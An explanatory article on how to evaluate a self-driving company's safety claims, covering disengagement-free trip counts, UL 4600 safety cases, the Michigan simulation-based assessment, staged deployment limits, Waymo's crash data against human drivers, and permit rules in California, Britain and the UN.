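Checking for missed errors takes a lot of work. If the reviewers watch 300 trips chosen at random and find no errors, then by the 3/n rule there could still be errors on up to 1 per cent of trips, or one every 500 miles. To support the figure in the claim, they would have to review all 5,000 trips, though software could pick out moments when another road user braked or swerved near the vehicle. If they found just one error, such as a left turn that forced an oncoming driver to brake, the company would have to weaken its claim to about one error per 5,300 miles.

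Other parts of the safety case hardly involve the trips. Engineers can test whether the vehicle stops safely by itself by disconnecting a sensor or shutting down a computer on a closed course. The company can test whether remote assistants could cope with a power cut by sending them simulated requests from several hundred vehicles at once. The trips still help in smaller ways, because engineers can turn the recordings into regression tests for later software and use the log of ride requests to see which journeys people want to make.

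### UL 4600 and Waymo's release criteria

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard for safety cases of this kind that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020. The standard lists subjects that a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must address, such as sensors, machine learning, maintenance and encounters with pedestrians, and the developer must explain why any omitted subject does not apply. It does not prescribe a mileage or a set of road tests, but it does require an independent assessment. After release, the developer must keep checking that the assumptions in the case still hold.

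The independent assessment matters because the people who write a safety case usually want the vehicle released. But UL 4600 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so a developer can follow it carefully and still accept too much risk.

Waymo organises its release decision by the source of each hazard, which *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists as architectural, behavioural or in-service operational. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's own systems, such as a failed sensor or brake controller. Behavioural hazards come from how a working vehicle drives, such as turning left too close to an oncoming car. In-service hazards come from running the service, such as a stopped vehicle blocking a fire engine. Waymo evaluates every new combination of software and hardware against its acceptance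 criteria in all three areas.

The 5,000 trips are mainly evidence about behavioural hazards. Pony.ai's crash after its software shut down came from an architectural hazard, and the San Francisco power cut exposed an in-service hazard. Counting takeovers on ordinary trips would probably not have revealed either hazard.

Waymo's published criteria show outsiders what the company considers, but not how well a given vehicle did. Liu and colleagues complain that companies disclose little about their tests, and they want an outside organisation to test the vehicles as well.

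### Creating dangerous situations on purpose

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, designed such an assessment and published it in two parts in October 2026. The testers watch how the vehicle drives and don't need access to its software, so they could in principle test any company's vehicle. The assessment consists of a competency test and a longer test in simulated traffic.

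In the competency test, the vehicle faces set situations, as a learner does in a driving test. The researchers chose 14 skills, including responding to a car that cuts in, turning left across traffic and reacting to a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk. For cut-ins, they took 11,701 real examples from a public dataset and graded each combination of distance and speed by how hard the vehicle would have to brake. They left out combinations that needed almost no response and those in which no human driver could have avoided a crash, and they ran the most tests on the hardest of the rest. They ran each case three times, and a single collision meant the vehicle failed that skill.

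A pass is supposed to show competence with 95 per cent confidence, but this assumes that a vehicle that passes one case will also pass slightly different ones. In their cut-in example, the researchers assumed there was zero chance of a hidden failure near a passed case. That is generous, because driving software can fail abruptly when conditions change slightly.

The longer test, which the researchers call the Driving Intelligence Test, puts the vehicle into continuous simulated traffic. The simulated drivers imitate recorded human drivers and occasionally make a human mistake, such as overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. Such mistakes rarely cause a crash, so an ordinary simulation would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. At each moment, the researchers therefore identify the other vehicle most likely to cause a crash and make its dangerous manoeuvres much more frequent,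 while the rest of the traffic drives normally.

A simple count of crashes in this traffic would greatly exaggerate the danger. The researchers correct for this with importance sampling, which gives each simulated trip a weight according to how common it would be in normal traffic. Call a crash A and the n simulated trips x₁ to xₙ. The estimated chance of a crash is then

P(A) ≈ (1/n) × [W(x₁)P(A|x₁) + … + W(xₙ)P(A|xₙ)], with W(x) = P(x)/q(x)

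Here P(A|x) is the chance of a crash on trip x, P(x) is the probability of that trip in normal traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the altered traffic. The program finds the weight of a whole trip by multiplying the ratios for every moment when it changed another driver's behaviour.

Suppose that in real traffic another car runs a red light in front of the vehicle at one junction in 10,000, and the simulator raises this to one in ten. Each simulated junction with a red-light runner gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. If the vehicle crosses 1,000 junctions, meets 100 red-light runners and collides with 20 of them, the weighted estimate is (20 × 0.001)/1,000, or one crash per 50,000 junctions. Without the weights, the estimate would be one crash per 50 junctions. In an ordinary simulation, the vehicle would have to cross about a million junctions to have 20 such crashes.

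The method saves this much only if the simulator mostly generates situations in which the software is likely to crash. In the example, each of the 900 junctions without a red-light runner has a weight of 1.11, so one crash at any of them would make the estimate about 57 times as high. The researchers predict which manoeuvres are dangerous from how human drivers would cope with them, but driving software may fail in situations that a person would handle safely.

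### What the Michigan test found

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, on a simulated copy of the Mcity test track. The system passed six of the 14 skills tested. It followed other cars, obeyed traffic lights and gave way to pedestrians at crosswalks without a collision. But it hit the pedestrian in 79 per cent of runs where one crossed elsewhere, and the oncoming vehicle in 71 per cent of runs where one strayed into its lane. Over about 3,500 episodes of simulated traffic, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan.

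A vehicle that bad would crash about 75 times in 25,000 miles if nobody intervened, so 5,000 trips without a takeover would also have ruled it out. The simulation ruled it out without endangering anybody and helped to explain the failures. In a small roundabout, for example, the software sometimes replanned its path around an entering car and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, and the competency test assumes that such abrupt failures don't occur. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

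The accuracy of the estimated crash rate depends on how closely the simulated traffic matches real traffic. If drivers in the red-light example actually run the light at one junction in 5,000, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and simulating more junctions will not correct the error.

In Liu and colleagues' simulation, human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. This match is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the method adjusts how often simulated drivers make each kind of mistake until their crashes resemble real ones. Liu and colleagues had no real measurements of traffic density, speeds or waiting times to compare with those in the simulation. Even a perfect match with traffic made up of human drivers wouldn't show how people behave around a robotaxi.

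The simulator also gave the vehicle the exact position of every other road user, which bypassed the software that interprets camera and laser images. The tests would therefore have missed a fault like the misclassification in Tempe. They also covered only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, with a speed limit of 30 mph.

On the physical track, the researchers tested a Tesla Model 3 with a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. Tesla's driver-assistance software passed all ten cases, five for each of two skills. Ten passes in a random sample would show only that the software probably fails in fewer than 26 per cent of such cases. The researchers ran these tests to show that outsiders can test a commercial car without the maker's help.

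The company with the 5,000 trips could use them to check a simulator of its own city. The trips cover 25,000 miles and include few serious hazards but thousands of lane changes, short gaps and cautious stops. If the simulated traffic produced these about as often as the real traffic did, the company would have more reason to trust the simulator's estimates of rarer events.

### Starting with a few vehicles

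Simulation and track tests will leave some doubt that only driverless operation can resolve. In a staged release, the company begins with a few vehicles in a narrow domain and decides in advance which events will make it halt the release. It adds vehicles, streets or hours only when the previous stage has produced enough data.

For example, suppose the human benchmark is four police-reportable crashes per million miles. The company starts with 20 vehicles that each drive 100 miles a day, and it will stop if they reach four such crashes within 250,000 miles, which takes about four months. If they don't, it expands to 200 vehicles and drives another 2.5 million miles with a limit of 16 crashes.

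| Crash rate compared with human drivers | Chance of reaching the limit of 4 with 20 vehicles | Chance of reaching the limit of 16 with 200 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2% | 5% |
| Twice as high | 14% | 84% |
| 5 times as high | 73% | Over 99% |
| 10 times as high | 99% | Over 99% |

If the vehicle crashes ten times as often as human drivers, the small fleet would reveal the problem after about 100,000 miles on average. If it crashes twice as often, the small fleet would usually not reveal the problem, but the larger fleet probably would. The company could get the same data sooner by starting with 200 vehicles, but it needs time to investigate each crash. During a two-week investigation, 200 vehicles with ten times the human crash rate would have about 11 more crashes, compared with about one for 20 vehicles.

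Some events should halt the service the first time they happen, such as a vehicle driving off with a person underneath it or keeping an ambulance from a patient. The service should stay halted until engineers understand what happened. A limit on the number of crashes would not have helped much at Cruise, whose vehicles drove millions of miles before one dragged a pedestrian. A company should file its limits with the regulator before deployment, because managers under pressure from investors may be tempted to explain away a crash that exceeds them.

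Under the rules of April 2026, California's regulator can impose such limits itself by reducing a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or by requiring a test driver to return to the vehicle under certain conditions. According to the California State Assembly, the company can ask the regulator to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it fixed the problem.

### Waymo's driverless crashes

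Waymo has taken this kind of expansion furthest in the United States, and it publishes both its mileage and its crashes. Its latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with a benchmark for human drivers on surface streets, adjusted for where its vehicles drove.

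| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts in the table are calculated from the differences Waymo publishes. The intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rate, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

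The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. Waymo's vehicles had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 13, but that difference could be due to chance.

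An outside study found a similar advantage with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the company's rate of police-reportable crashes 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The rates were 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. Based on Waymo's 64 such crashes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is about 60 to 76 per cent. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few miles.

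The IIHS researchers had to judge from each company's description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They kept about 22 per cent of 736 crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* applied a similar written test and kept nearly 27 per cent. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, the reduction would be about 61 per cent instead of 68, so the finding of a reduction doesn't depend on the researchers' exact threshold.

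Critics point out that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. The IIHS researchers acknowledged this too (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of the 167 driverless crashes that the paper compared with human ones, and in 44 per cent of those with a passenger on board. If Waymo's crashes followed this pattern and its vehicles had always carried somebody, it would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, which is still 72 per cent below the human benchmark. Waymo adds that airbags inflate whether or not anybody is inside, and its crashes in which an airbag inflated are down by as much as its injury crashes.

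Robotaxis might also provoke crashes by braking abruptly. Federal investigators looked into this at Cruise in 2023, after complaints that other cars had run into its vehicles. Waymo's figures include such crashes, and the IIHS study found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's vehicles 40 per cent less often than they did human-driven ones.

Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. According to Waymo, its vehicles had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of all ages and 90 per cent fewer than those from the model years 2018 to 2021. The similarity of these figures suggests that including older cars in the human average explains little of the difference between Waymo's vehicles and human-driven cars.

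The human benchmark also depends on whether we count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. The upper limit from the 5,000 trips is about 36 times the human rate if we count crashed vehicles, and 63 times if we use RAND's count of crashes.

The data are now enough to conclude that Waymo's vehicles have had far fewer injury and airbag crashes than the average human driver on surface streets in its main cities. The result for serious injuries is also statistically clear, although it rests on three crashes. The data do not yet settle how the two compare on deaths. At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would occur over 271.3 million miles, so even one death would leave the comparison undecided. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to settle the question.

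The IIHS study did not cover freeways, where human drivers have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes, and Waymo has only limited mileage there. Waymo's figures also combine many software versions, so a good average can't show that the newest version is safe.

### Testing on the public

Even a careful staged release puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. Schneier quotes a co-author of the book *Driving Intelligence* who finds it odd that companies keep testing on public roads after deaths and injuries, when a drug trial with so many deaths would surely have been halted. On this view, a company can't excuse a death by arguing that human drivers would have killed people anyway.

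The analogy is weaker than it first appears, because doctors stop a trial when patients who receive the drug do clearly worse than those who don't, not merely because a patient dies. But patients in a trial have consented to it, and a pedestrian can't decline to share a crossing with a robotaxi.

Schneier contrasts this with a New York Times article by a neurosurgeon, who points out that doctors also end trials early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. More than 39,000 Americans died in motor vehicle crashes in the year he describes. If Waymo's figures are right and its miles replaced human driving one for one, delaying its service would have led to about 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths so far.

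Waymo also cites a RAND model in which releasing vehicles that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it applies only to vehicles that are safer than human drivers, and the company with the 5,000 trips doesn't yet know whether its vehicle is.

The company would also save few people by deploying faster. Human drivers would have about one reportable crash over the first 250,000 miles of the staged release, so even a perfect vehicle could prevent only one. The benefits become large when the fleet is large, and by then the company has crash data to justify the expansion. A small first stage therefore limits the harm from an unsafe vehicle while giving up little of the benefit of a safe one.

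The people who live near the first vehicles still bear a risk that mostly benefits others. The company owes them at least notice of each stage of deployment, a public account of every crash, and oversight by an outside body that can refuse the next expansion.

### What permit rules can prove

California requires at least 50,000 test miles per phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Before driverless deployment, a company needs a total of at least 100,000 miles for light vehicles or a million for heavy ones, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to drive these miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", so it can't drive them all on a single easy road. The company must also certify that the vehicle is incapable of driving itself outside that domain.

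A company that later wants to change the terms of its permit, such as its days of operation, has to update its safety case and, for light vehicles, drive another 25,000 test miles, the same distance as the 5,000 trips.

Meeting these minimums proves little by itself. A vehicle with the average human rate of 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles has an 85 per cent chance of completing 50,000 driverless miles without a crash. A vehicle that crashes ten times as often still has a 19 per cent chance. For a heavy truck, even a million miles without a failure would put an upper bound of only about three per million miles on its failure rate, and a safety driver would have been on board for half of those miles.

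The mileage condition doesn't require an incident-free record. The company must submit its crash and hard-braking reports and any cases of a driverless vehicle getting stuck, and the department decides how much they matter. The minimums are still useful because they keep a company from going straight from simulation to carrying passengers, and they give the regulator some data from relevant roads.

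Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case, which must cover faults in the vehicle, functions that work as designed but aren't good enough, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. Some commenters objected that these requirements go further than the definition in UL 4600, but the department rejected the objection. The department may consult outside experts about the safety case.

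The department can grant a deployment permit only if testing has satisfied it that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define. The lack of a definition lets officials respond to faults that the rule-makers didn't foresee. It also prevents companies from knowing in advance how much evidence will be enough, and makes it hard for the public to tell whether officials demanded too little.

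Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver, and crash statistics can't easily show whether a vehicle meets it, because nobody records how many miles careful and competent people drive. Waymo has the same difficulty with its model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, so it uses the model to assess how well its vehicles avoid collisions, not to calculate a crash rate.

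UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, prohibits the system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety documents and test the car on tracks and public roads. Neither the British act nor the UN regulation sets a minimum number of test miles.

### Questions to ask about a disengagement-free run

Anyone who hears that a vehicle has completed thousands of trips without a disengagement can put these questions to the company:

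- What did you count as a disengagement, and did anyone remove events from the log afterwards?
- Who chose the trips, and which requests did you refuse because of the place, the hour or the weather?
- Did you fix the start and end of the run in advance, and how did your other runs go?
- How many of the miles did the vehicle drive with the software that will carry passengers?
- How do you know that the safety drivers were watching, and has anyone searched the recordings for errors they missed?
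- How often did remote staff help, and how many vehicles can they help at once?
- How many crashes would human drivers have had over the same distance on the same roads?
- What does the vehicle do when its own systems fail and nobody is inside?
- Which events will make you stop the driverless service, and who outside the company can make you do it?
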